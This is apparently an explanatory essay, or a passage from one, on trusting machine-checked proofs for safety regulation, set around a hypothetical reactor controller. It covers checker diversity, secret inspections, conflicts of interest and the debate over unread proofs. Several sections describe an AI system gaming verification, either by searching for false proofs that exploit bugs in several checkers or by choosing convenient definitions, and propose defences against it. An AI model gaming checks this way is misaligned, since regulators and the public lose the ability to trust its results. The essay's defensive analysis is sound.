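Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced one also made mistakes that others had made. In the original paper, the researchers cautiously concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independent failures would predict, not that they are useless.

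It is also very hard to show that a particular set of programs is independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Joint failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to count them.

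AI has made extra versions much cheaper, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, so a regulator could easily have ten new proof checkers written. But if one AI model wrote all ten, it might repeat a misunderstanding as the students did. Three checkers written by different people, in different programming languages and with different algorithms, would probably be worth more.

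Proof checkers do have one advantage over the programs in the experiment. The official can refuse the proof unless every checker accepts it, instead of going by a majority vote. A single correct checker is then enough to stop a false proof.

### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose that each of two checkers has a 1 per cent chance of passing a given false proof. The figure is invented, and probably too high for a good checker, but it makes the arithmetic easy. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that both pass the proof is

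$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%.$$

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both. These shared failures have a probability of 0.1 × 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, and in each of them both checkers pass the false proof. The remaining failures, 0.9 per cent for each checker, are independent. The chance that both pass it is now

$$0.001 + 0.009 \times 0.009 = 0.001081 \approx 0.11\%,$$

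which is about eleven times as high. Almost all of it comes from the shared failures. If half of the failures shared a cause, the result would be about 0.5 per cent, and the second checker would only have halved the risk.

Adding a third checker with the same shared weakness would lower the total only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent. Keeping two checkers but cutting the shared part from a tenth to a twentieth would lower it to about 0.06 per cent. The official therefore gains more by making her two checkers less alike than by adding a third of the same kind.

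### Proofs designed to fool the checkers

Both figures, 0.01 and 0.11 per cent, are for a false proof that arises by accident. They do not apply to someone who looks for a file that both checkers will accept. Such a person, or an AI system under pressure to produce an accepted proof, can try one false proof after another and submit only one that passes. If each attempt has probability *q* of fooling both checkers, the chance that at least one of *n* separate attempts succeeds is

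$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With *q* at 0.01 per cent and 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. With *q* at 0.11 per cent, success is almost certain. The formula understates the risk, because a determined searcher does not guess at random. The source code of Lean's checkers is public, and each rejected file can help in designing the next.

A searcher can also fool two checkers that don't share a bug. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel and an old copy of nanoda by using a different bug in each. According to Reservoir, Lean's directory of software packages, comparator can run nanoda as well as Lean's kernel, and its guarantee then holds if either one is correct. This protects well against accidents, but not against someone who has found a way to exploit bugs in both together.

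Breitner writes that using several checkers served Lean well for many years, until AI models became very good at finding bugs. A checker with a soundness proof, such as con-leche, is a better defence against them. If no file can fool the checker, no amount of searching will find one that does.

The official can make a search harder in other ways. She can wait until the supplier has handed over the proof before choosing the checkers, and include one that is not public, so that nobody could have tested a proof against it beforehand. She can also keep the file and run newer checkers on it each year, since a trick that works on today's checkers may not work on later ones. And she can have an expert look for strange constructions, as Buzzard did with the Fermat proof. These precautions are useful even if she doesn't suspect the supplier of fraud, because an AI system might find a loophole while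 searching for a proof, and the supplier might not notice.

### When the supplier will not publish the proof

The reactor supplier may refuse to publish its proof because competitors could learn from it how the controller works. This concern is reasonable but doesn't justify keeping everything secret, so the official should first ask which parts need protection. She and the town council need to see the formal statement and the axiom list, but they don't need to read several hundred thousand lines of proof.

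However, the theorem's statement includes a definition of the controller, which the supplier may want to hide. If the theorem is about a small filter between the AI system and the valves, the supplier could publish the filter and keep the AI system secret. Otherwise, only people who have agreed to keep the controller's details secret can judge what the theorem means.

The simplest arrangement is a confidential inspection. Experts sign a confidentiality agreement, receive the export, and run their own checkers on an offline computer. If the supplier insists on holding the inspection at its own offices, the experts should bring the computer. They can then report which statement they checked, which programs they used, and the results, without disclosing the proof.

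Such an inspection can be as strict as the Riemann checks were, but far fewer people can take part. The dozens of others who compiled the same files as Sutherland would probably have noticed a mistake by Sutherland, but a mistake by two inspectors may go unnoticed. The council's consultant has to trust the inspectors' result. The supplier may also try to choose the inspectors, or forbid them in the agreement to mention problems. So the regulator should appoint them, and the agreement should allow them to report any failure. The regulator should also keep a sealed copy of the export for later checks and publish its fingerprint, which doesn't show that the proof is correct but prevents anyone from replacing the file unnoticed.

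Cryptography offers some evidence to people who aren't allowed to see the file. One method uses a processor with a secret key built in by its manufacturer. The processor runs the checker in a protected part of its memory, then signs a message containing the verdict and the fingerprints of the checker and the proof. Anyone can verify the signature, but they must trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. Researchers have broken the defences of several such chips, and a supplier that runs the check on its own premises has the best opportunity to tamper with one.

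Another method, a zero-knowledge proof, does not depend on special hardware. Let *C* be the checker and *S* the public statement. The supplier produces a certificate that it has a file *π* for which

$$C(\pi, S) = \text{accept},$$

and the certificate reveals practically nothing else about *π*. Other people can verify it quickly on an ordinary computer. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh presented a system called zkPi that does this for Lean proofs, though it could handle only a minority of Mathlib's theorems within a few minutes each.

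Producing a certificate for a large proof can take too long, because it can require many thousands of times as much computing as running the checker. If the factor were 10,000, the 1,100 processor hours for the reactor's boxes would become 11 million, or about fifteen months on a thousand processors, and the official has three months. Someone would also have to confirm that the equations behind the certificate correctly describe the checker.

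Secrecy also makes a bug in the checker more dangerous. If *C* has a soundness bug, the supplier can produce a valid certificate for a false theorem, and nobody outside can examine the file for signs of a trick or run another checker on it. The supplier would have to make a new certificate for each additional checker and after each bug fix.

For the reactor, the official would do best to insist on confidential inspection and to publish the statement, the axiom list and the inspectors' logs. A cryptographic certificate from the supplier would give the council some additional evidence that does not depend on the inspectors' honesty, but she should not accept it in place of the file.

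## Finding out who gains if the proof is believed

Most of the people whose word the official relies on have something to gain or lose from the verdict on the reactor proof, which gives them a conflict of interest. To find these conflicts, she can list who wrote the statement, who produced the proof, who built the checkers, who ran them and who published the result. Then she can ask who pays each of them and what they would lose if the proof failed.

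| Role | Who did it | Who pays them | What they lose if the proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement | The supplier's engineers | The supplier | The sale |
| Produced the proof | An AI system under the same engineers | The supplier, which also pays the AI company | The sale, and a success for the AI company to advertise |
| Built the checkers | Lean's developers and outside programmers | Donors and employers | Their reputation, if a checker accepted a false proof |
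| Ran the check | The supplier's engineer, then two outside groups | The supplier pays the engineer, and the regulator pays the groups | The engineer loses the sale, and the groups lose nothing if their fee does not depend on the result |
| Published the result | The company that runs the plant | Its customers | Permission to run the plant more cheaply |

The timing of the loss matters. A salesman on commission loses money if the regulator rejects the proof this year, but he may have left the firm by the time a vessel bursts. An insurer loses little if the proof is rejected and a great deal if a vessel explodes, so its engineers have good reason to look for mistakes.

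A person's stake in the verdict changes how strongly their opinion counts as evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong. Suppose the supplier's engineer would approve 99 per cent of correct proofs and 90 per cent of flawed ones. By the rule Goldman used, the engineer's approval multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. An official who starts at even odds would then be only 52 per cent confident in the proof. Suppose the council's consultant, whose client wants a refusal, would approve half of all correct proofs and 2 per cent of flawed ones. The consultant's approval would multiply the odds by 25 and raise the official's confidence from 50 to 96 per cent. The consultant's objection would lower it only to 34 per cent, because the consultant also objects to half of all correct proofs.

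Kevin Buzzard was in roughly the consultant's position when he checked Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the company had finished before his own project did. His favourable report was therefore better evidence than the company's announcement.

### The abc conjecture

A mathematical question can stay open even when everyone's interests are clear. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT) and said they proved the abc conjecture.

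The conjecture is about positive whole numbers with no common factor for which *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *c* is smaller than *d*. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so *d* is 210. There are exceptions, such as 3 + 125 = 128, where *d* is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. According to the conjecture, *c* is rarely much larger than *d*. More exactly, for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy

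$$c > d^{\,1+\varepsilon}.$$

Few mathematicians could follow Mochizuki's papers. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, Cathy O'Neil (2012) argued that anyone who announces a proof is responsible for convincing other mathematicians, who have no duty to decipher it. Seven years later, the magazine Inference (2019) still described his supporters as few but very confident.

The dispute is about Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. The proof turns each triple into a curve with a height *h*, which measures how large the numbers are. As Mochizuki (2026) summarises the idea in *On the Formalization of IUT*, multiplying the height by a large number *N* leaves it unchanged apart from a small error *C*. In that case

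$$N h \le h + C, \quad\text{so}\quad h \le \frac{C}{N-1},$$

which limits how large the numbers can be. But the argument works only if *h* means the same thing on both sides. In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap at this step that, in their view, no small change could repair. Roughly, they thought Mochizuki had measured the two sides on different scales, and that the inequality becomes useless once both are on the same scale. Mochizuki rejected their reading of his theory.

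In April 2020 the 600-page proof found a publisher. Yirka (2020) reported in *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* that it would appear in a journal of which Mochizuki is editor-in-chief. His own institute at Kyoto runs the journal. Fukui recounts that a special committee led by Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa, which excluded Mochizuki, made the decision to publish. The papers came out in 2021.

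The recusal removed the most obvious danger, that Mochizuki would vote on his own papers. The committee still had a stake in the decision, because Kashiwara and Tamagawa worked at the same institute as he did, and a proof of a famous conjecture would raise the institute's standing. A famous mistake in its journal would damage that standing, so they also had a reason to avoid publishing a flawed proof. An unconnected journal would have looked more independent, but it would have struggled to find referees who understood the theory and had not learned it from Mochizuki or his colleagues.

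Recusal also did not answer the objection. Mathematicians who had read Scholze and Stix's report wanted to know why Corollary 3.12 follows, and they could not learn that from a committee's vote. Most of them still do not accept the proof.

The critics have stakes too. Scholze won a Fields Medal in 2018 and would lose face if the step turned out to be sound. Kirti Joshi disagrees with both sides in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025). He argues that Mochizuki never properly proved the existence of the many structures his argument compares, but that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they cannot exist. Joshi has developed his own version of the theory, so he gains if people agree with him. These interests are a reason to discount everyone's confidence a little, but they don't show whether the step is valid.

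A formal proof would make most of the interests irrelevant, and Mochizuki is working on one. In his April 2026 report, he divides the work into five stages and says his group is early in the first, which covers the disputed step. He calls the Lean code "skeletal" and says it needs more detail before he can release it. He considers the logic simple, and values Lean less for checking it than for communicating it in a form that accusations and fatigue cannot affect.

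A separate project called LANA has ties to both camps. Its core members include Yuichiro Hoshi, from Mochizuki's institute, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who led the formalisation of a difficult theorem by Scholze, according to ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026). In July 2026 the project's members were still suspending judgement. Many could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, and in particular why two calculations of the same quantity must agree, as the university explained in *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). They do not know whether the gap is in the proof or in their own understanding. Fourteen years after the papers appeared, nobody has a complete formal version that a kernel could check.

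### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Changing who pays the checkers can do much more than asking one person with a stake in the result to leave the room. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of such a change in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants that might pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the measurements usually cost, which suggests that auditors often did not take them all. The regulator thought the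 reports were useless and hardly reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose half of them at random and changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the readings without warning. Each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a second visit.
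- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut false reports by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also reduced their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

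The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though they found some separate evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that results may differ in other industries and countries. Still, the evidence is unusually good because they compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements at the same plants and also measured the effect on pollution.

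The findings apply more to the reactor's assumptions than to its proof. Someone who runs a proof checker can't easily misreport the result, since anyone with the file can run it again. But the person who times the relief valve can misreport the time as easily as an auditor can misreport a pollution reading. The regulator should therefore choose and pay whoever tests the valve and the sensor, at a fee that does not depend on the result. If the log repeatedly shows 1.9 seconds, just under the two-second limit, she should have someone else time the valve.

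Second visits do not have to be frequent. If a tester invents *n* results and the regulator repeats each test with a probability of 20 per cent, the chance that she repeats at least one of the invented tests is

$$1 - 0.8^n,$$

which is 89 per cent for ten results. The tester must not know in advance which tests she will repeat.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators sometimes let a company's own employees do part of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some aircraft certification work to manufacturers, and Boeing employees did part of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings.

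The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) investigated the aircraft's certification, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical. In a passage quoted by Good Morning America, the committee wrote that Boeing had thereby kept critical information from pilots and played down MCAS as a new system, "in order to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and more pilot training.

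A classification like this determines how closely anyone looks at a system. A second team that repeated Boeing's analysis but kept the classification would probably have missed the same danger. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". A reactor can have the same problem if its controller satisfies a theorem that leaves out the most dangerous behaviour.

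People disagree about how far delegation was to blame. The head of the FAA, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken but admitted that it could improve. One group of experts found the certification process effective, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. But the US transport department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that delegation was part of the problem. A later panel, set up under a 2020 law, made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing. The FAA says in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it agreed with all of them.

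Delegation has an advantage because a manufacturer's engineers usually know the product best. For much the same reason, CERN, the European physics laboratory, relied largely on its own physicists to review the safety of its collider. The reactor official will need the supplier's engineers to explain the controller, but she should not let them decide which parts are important enough for her to examine.

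### Who gains from the AI proofs of 2026

Anthropic gains if people believe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because it sells access to its model Claude, which helped find the proof, and a famous proof is good advertising. The company also employs Alpöge, who announced the proof, and Claude wrote con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted it.

The people who certified the proof also had interests. Many of Lean's developers work for the Lean FRO, a non-profit that endorsed the certificate together with the Mathlib Initiative. In 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of a trading firm, gave each organization five million dollars. The Lean FRO's other funders include the Sloan Foundation and Simons Foundation International, whose sister organization, the Simons Foundation, published an admiring article about Lean in June 2026.

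AI companies have joined the Lean FRO's funders. Harmonic, whose AI system writes Lean proofs, announced its first donation in February 2026. In July, Amazon announced the largest single donation in the organisation's history. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, works for Amazon's cloud business, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. The Lean FRO's public history records no donation from Anthropic.

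None of this is improper, and some of it encourages accuracy. Amazon uses Lean to verify parts of its software, including rules about who may access customers' data, so it would suffer if Lean accepted false proofs. De Moura published detailed accounts of the kernel bugs found in 2026 even though they embarrassed his project. But Lean's developers and funders all benefit if people trust Lean, and certifying the most famous proof of the year helps build that trust. Lawrence Paulson, Lean's sharpest critic that summer, created a rival proof assistant, so he had an opposing interest.

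Most of these interests matter little when others can repeat the check. Anthropic wanted a success, but that could not change the result when nanoda checked the exported proof on computers at MIT and Waterloo. The theorem's truth also does not depend on the employee who announced it, since readers can ignore the announcement and run the files. Repeating the check protects them less well from a misleading description, such as the advertisements for VIPER, because a check can succeed while the advertisement overstates what the check showed.

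Claude's part in writing con-leche is less of a worry because people wrote the official kernel and nanoda, and both accepted the proof. Regulators can now easily compare checkers this way because, according to de Moura, Lean comes with four besides the official one, and one command, `lake check --paranoid`, runs them all. He also expects someone to complete the soundness proof of lean4lean, the checker Mario Carneiro began, within a few months. That would give regulators a proved checker with a different origin from con-leche.

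Funding matters for similar reasons. A donor might influence which features Lean's developers build first, or how quickly they admit a fault. The donor has much less influence over a checker that an outsider wrote and anyone can compile. So the official can accept a good deal of Lean's funding coming from donors with a stake in the result, provided that at least one of her checkers comes from people who do not depend on that money.

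### Interests that a repeated check cannot remove

Whoever chooses the statement to be proved can serve their own interests even if the proof is correct. The Riemann hypothesis was safe from this because experts had settled its statement in Mathlib before Alpöge began. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also had a well-known goal. According to Anthropic, people wrote only that one-line statement, while Claude agents wrote all the intermediate statements, checked one another's and proved them. This is harmless for Fermat's theorem because an intermediate statement matters only if it helps prove the goal, and the kernel checks whether it does.

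It would be riskier for the reactor, because the main theorem uses definitions of the pressure, valve and controller that are not in Mathlib. If an AI system wrote them while searching for a proof, it had a reason to choose ones that made the proof easier. The official should ask who wrote each definition in the theorem's statement, and whether anyone changed one after a proof attempt failed.

The model of the plant gives the supplier similar freedom, because someone has to choose a figure for the maximum rate at which the reaction gives off heat. A low figure benefits both the supplier and the company, since it makes the theorem easier to prove and allows the company to run the plant harder. Checking the proof with more kernels would not reveal that the figure is too low, because every kernel takes it as given. The laboratory that measures the heat should therefore answer to the regulator,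 as the auditors did in the Gujarat experiment.

Finally, nobody can repeat a check on an unpublished proof. On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous results in number theory. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he has so far released only the statements, in Lean files where `sorry` stands in for every proof. He has said that the proofs will be out soon, and the mathematician Daniel Litt expects the same. One commentator compared the release to Robert Hooke's law of springs, which Hooke published as an anagram in 1676 to establish that he had discovered it first.

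Releasing the statements early lets people look for mistakes in them before a proof makes everyone eager to accept them. But a checker needs the proof itself, and Alpöge's success with the Riemann hypothesis is only a reason to expect one. Mathematicians lose little by waiting. If the new proof passes, it will settle the abc conjecture but not the dispute over Corollary 3.12, because a true conclusion does not show that Mochizuki's argument for it was valid.

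In the reactor case, the missing material may be less obvious than a `sorry`. Suppose the supplier first tried to prove that the pressure stays below 80 bar even if the valve takes five seconds to open. The AI system found a case in which the pressure reached 95 bar, so the engineers changed the assumption to two seconds and obtained their proof. The theorem is true and the application contains no false sentence, but it leaves out the failed attempt, which would have warned the official that a slightly slow valve can be dangerous.

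The supplier has no commercial reason to mention this, and no checker will reveal it. The official should ask for every earlier version of the statement, with the date and reason for each change, and for every case the AI system found where the pressure exceeded the limit. She should also ask the engineers to confirm in writing that the list is complete, so that anyone who leaves something out risks more than losing the sale.

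## Whether anyone needs to understand the proof

Even if the supplier hands over its earlier drafts, two outside groups repeat the check, and every kernel accepts the reactor proof, there may be nobody who can say why the pressure stays below 80 bar. An AI system wrote most of the proof, and the supplier's engineers may have read little beyond the statement. Levent Alpöge was in a similar position with the Riemann hypothesis. Fukui reports that Alpöge released only Lean code because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

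Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since 1979 about whether anyone should rely on a proof that no person has read or could read.

### The social process

In the 1970s some computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct, much as mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that these computer scientists had misunderstood mathematics, since mathematicians do not trust a theorem just because somebody has written down a proof.

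"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. Both proofs involved complicated calculations. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's, but neither did. Opinion turned against the Japanese result only after a third group proved the American one.

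According to De Millo and colleagues, confidence in a theorem comes from what people do with it. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues and writes it up if they find it believable. Referees and then other readers look at it. Those who accept it restate it in their own terms, simplify it, generalise it and use it in other work. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of the theorem of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. At each stage, someone may notice a mistake.

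A proof about even a small program can fill dozens of pages with shallow detail, so nobody explains it to a friend or borrows an idea from it, as mathematicians do with each other's proofs. Real programs also keep changing, and a proof about one version may not apply to a version that differs by a single line. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people can believe these proofs only "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

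They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who feel sure a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so any failure is a disaster. The designers of Euclid, a language for writing verified programs, had made no special provision for errors while a program runs, because they expected none.

De Millo and colleagues' account of how mathematicians come to trust a theorem is largely right, and it fits what journal editors said decades later about people finding mistakes when they use a result. But it shows only that reading and reuse are one source of confidence. To conclude that unread proofs deserve no confidence, they also needed to show that nothing else could provide it, such as a well-tested program that checks every step. They thought such a program was out of reach, and predicted that for real software "The message will never read 'VERIFIED.'"

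### The replies

That November the same journal printed a set of letters, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Several readers were delighted. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall one case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. In his experience, the expensive mistakes were in specifications that did not describe what users needed.

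Leslie Lamport disagreed, writing that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that he did not believe its correctness "is to be decided by a general election". He compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on a few diagrams.

The longest reply came from W. D. Maurer of George Washington University. He agreed that nobody can prove that a specification is what users want, but said that a proof can show whether a program meets its specification. He also thought nobody needed to read such proofs line by line, since programmers had learned to trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce. A good verifier would print what the program assumes and what it does along with "VERIFIED", much as Lean users now look at a theorem's statement and its axiom list.

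Maurer gave an example of a program proof that had excited him. A colleague could not see why a short sorting program always stops. The program compares the numbers at positions *I* and *I* + 1 in a list of 100. If they are in order, it moves forward one place. If not, it swaps them and moves back one place, or forward if it is at the start. Since *I* goes up and down, it was unclear that the program would ever finish. Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he thought of counting *U*, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order, and he drove back to tell his colleague. The quantity

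$$2U - I + 99$$

falls every time the program goes round its loop. Moving forward without a swap raises *I* by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap followed by a step back lowers both *U* and *I* by 1, so it again falls by 1. A swap at the start lowers it by 3. It can never be negative while the program is running, so the program must stop.

De Millo and colleagues answered that the story helped their case. Maurer had enjoyed the problem because the program was eleven lines long, and they doubted that he would have driven back for a report generator in someone's accounting software. They were probably right about that, but the story also shows that a person can understand why a program works from one line of algebra and leave the routine steps to a machine.

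They also said that there was no objective evidence that proofs worked as well as ordinary testing, which was fair in 1979. In 1995 Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, partly retracted his early hopes. Communications of the ACM quotes him as writing that the world "just does not suffer significantly" from the problems his research was meant to solve. Better evidence came later, when researchers tested CompCert and the three distributed systems and found no faults in the proved optimisations and protocols. Users of those systems were protected from such faults whether or not anyone had read the proofs.

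Thirty years after the original article, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) gave a more conciliatory answer in *Social processes, program verification and all that*. They accepted that mathematics and programming are both social but, following Donald MacKenzie, distinguished using a proof to certify that a claim is true from using it to explain why. A computer can do the certifying and leave people to look for the explanation.

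Asperti and colleagues add that some theorems may have no proof short enough to read. In any given logical system, there is no general limit on how long the shortest proof of a short statement can be. Anyone who insists on readable proofs may therefore have to give up some true and useful results. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues, in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations*, likewise describe modern proofs as "stretching the boundaries of what is humanly comprehensible". Lamport is a co-author, as are Kevin Buzzard and Lawrence Paulson, who disagree about much else.

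### Tymoczko's Martian

Also in 1979, Thomas Tymoczko raised a different objection, to the computer proof of the four colour theorem. He held that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, which means going through it from beginning to end and seeing that it is right. Nobody can do this with a thousand hours of calculation. Mathematicians who accept the result rely on evidence that the computer works, just as physicists rely on evidence that their instruments work. He argued that the theorem therefore rests partly on experience.

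He illustrated this with a Martian mathematician called Simon, who is so brilliant that other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Even if Simon is always right, the others believe him because of his record, which is not a proof.

The usual reply is that long human proofs rest on experience too. No single referee read the whole classification of finite simple groups, so anyone who accepted it before October 2026 was trusting the work of about a hundred mathematicians. Even checking a ten-page proof relies on fallible memory and attention. Tymoczko was right that trust in a computer proof is partly empirical, but so is trust in a human proof, and it is more useful to compare their track records. In a third of the papers he reviewed, George Bergman found errors that Lamport counted as serious. Proof checkers have also made mistakes, but anyone can run several on the same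 file and run them again after a repair.

Little changes for the official, because she could not survey the reactor proof even if a person had written it in fifty clear pages. But she loses the chance to question someone who had surveyed it.

### The argument returns in 2026

Lipton, one of the three original authors, restated their main point as a question in a 2019 blog post, *A Polemical Overreach?*: "Who proves that the specification is correct?" After OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, he returned to the subject with DeMillo, another of the three. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the release "industrial pollution" and makes three objections to machine-checked proofs.

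The first is about specification. Euler claimed around 1750 that any solid with flat faces satisfies

$$V - E + F = 2,$$

where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about another century to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton argue that a machine can just as easily prove a statement whose definitions are wrong.

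This objection holds up well. The mistranslated inequality in Terence Tao's project was an example of it, and VIPER was too, in a way. But DeMillo and Lipton also say that for truly interesting theorems "Formal provers will always report *FAILED*". By then Lean had accepted Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, and it accepted the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

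DeMillo and Lipton's second objection is that every checker needs a further checker. Harvey Abramson made a similar point in one of the 1979 letters, asking why anyone should believe a verifier that had verified itself. DeMillo and Lipton say that a mathematician has to trust the AI system that found the proof, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. But the mathematician does not have to trust the AI system, because the kernel checks the finished proof however it was found. They also take OpenAI's withdrawal of some papers as a sign that the whole pipeline is fragile, but the three papers retracted over a sign error had no Lean code, so those retractions show the danger of not checking.

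*When a High-Stakes Proof Can Be Trusted Enough to Act On* is also wrong about why two checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. It blames "shared architectural blind spots" and cites Paulson's post on Machine Logic, which says only that nanoda "somehow" missed the error too. But according to The Lean Language Reference, the false proof exploited a different bug in each checker. A better example would be the bogus proof described in the release notes that Lean (2026) published on 21 August. That proof relied on a single fault in the official kernel, and nanoda accepted it as well. Here the two checkers do seem to have shared a weakness, although Lean's developers believe that lean4lean was not affected.

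DeMillo and Lipton add that one false theorem in a shared library could undermine everything built on it, since anything follows from a contradiction. This is a real risk, but once developers repair the kernel, anyone can recheck the library and find the bad theorem, whereas a false lemma in a printed journal may remain there for decades.

Their third objection is that even a flawless proof is worth almost nothing if nobody can learn from it. Lipton's 2019 post gives a good example. When Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, others understood the proof within days, and within a week she and four colleagues had extended it to 24 dimensions. The Kepler proof led to nothing comparable.

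This complaint is serious for mathematicians looking for new ideas, but much weaker for people who only need to know whether a claim is true. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Until 2026 anyone who used it had to accept that condition. Alpöge's release covers the version of the hypothesis that the test needs, so people can now use the test without that condition and without following any of the argument.

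### Where the judgement went

Fukui takes almost the opposite view. He argues that referees have always done more than check the steps. They have also judged whether the theorem meant what the author said, whether others could follow the proof, and whether the result was important, and they have indirectly handed out credit. A kernel now checks the steps, and human judgement has moved to choosing the formal statement beforehand and explaining the proof afterwards. He uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why.

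Mathematicians already seem to be verifying proofs before explaining them. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians writing about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, were using Lean to claim credit for a theorem before writing an explanation. One of them held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Three days after the Riemann proof was certified, three mathematicians proposed a joint project to write a version that people can read. An early guide to the proof is 265 pages long and still assumes thirteen claims without proving them.

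Fukui's account fits the events of 2026 better than DeMillo and Lipton's does, but his claim that a kernel settles correctness "completely" is too strong given that summer's soundness bugs. The jobs are also less separate than he suggests, because people sometimes discover that a statement is wrong by working through its proof, as someone might have done with Tao's mistranslated inequality.

His own failed proof about magic squares also shows that formalisation can help people understand. His manuscript relied on a certain formula not being a perfect square, but such a formula can still have values that are perfect squares. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at *t* = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Lean would not accept the proof with this gap, so he had to state the missing claim as a separate assumption. Anyone who wants to judge his argument can now start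 with that assumption instead of reading the sixty-page manuscript from the beginning.

### What an explanation adds for the official

Suppose the official asks why the pressure stays below 80 bar, and an engineer who has studied the final version of the proof gives her this answer. The controller opens the relief valve as soon as a reading reaches *L* bar. A reading just below *L* may hide a true pressure that is higher by the sensor's error, *e*. A second then passes before the next reading, and the valve takes *T* seconds to open. All this time the pressure can rise by *r* bar per second. Once the valve is open, the pressure falls. The highest possible pressure is therefore

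$$P = L + e + r\,(1 + T).$$

With *L* = 61, *e* = 1, *r* = 6 and *T* = 2, this is 61 + 1 + 18 = 80 bar. The formal proof also covers temperature, feed and 40 million boxes, but the idea is the same, and the official can check this arithmetic herself.

She can now see which assumptions carry the weight, and what happens when one of them fails.

| What changes | Highest possible pressure |
|---|---|
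| Nothing | 80 bar |
| The sensor is wrong by 3 bar | 82 bar |
| One reading goes missing | 86 bar |
| An impure feed makes the pressure rise by 8 bar per second | 86 bar |
| The valve takes 5 seconds to open | 98 bar |
| The feed is impure and the valve takes 5 seconds | 110 bar |

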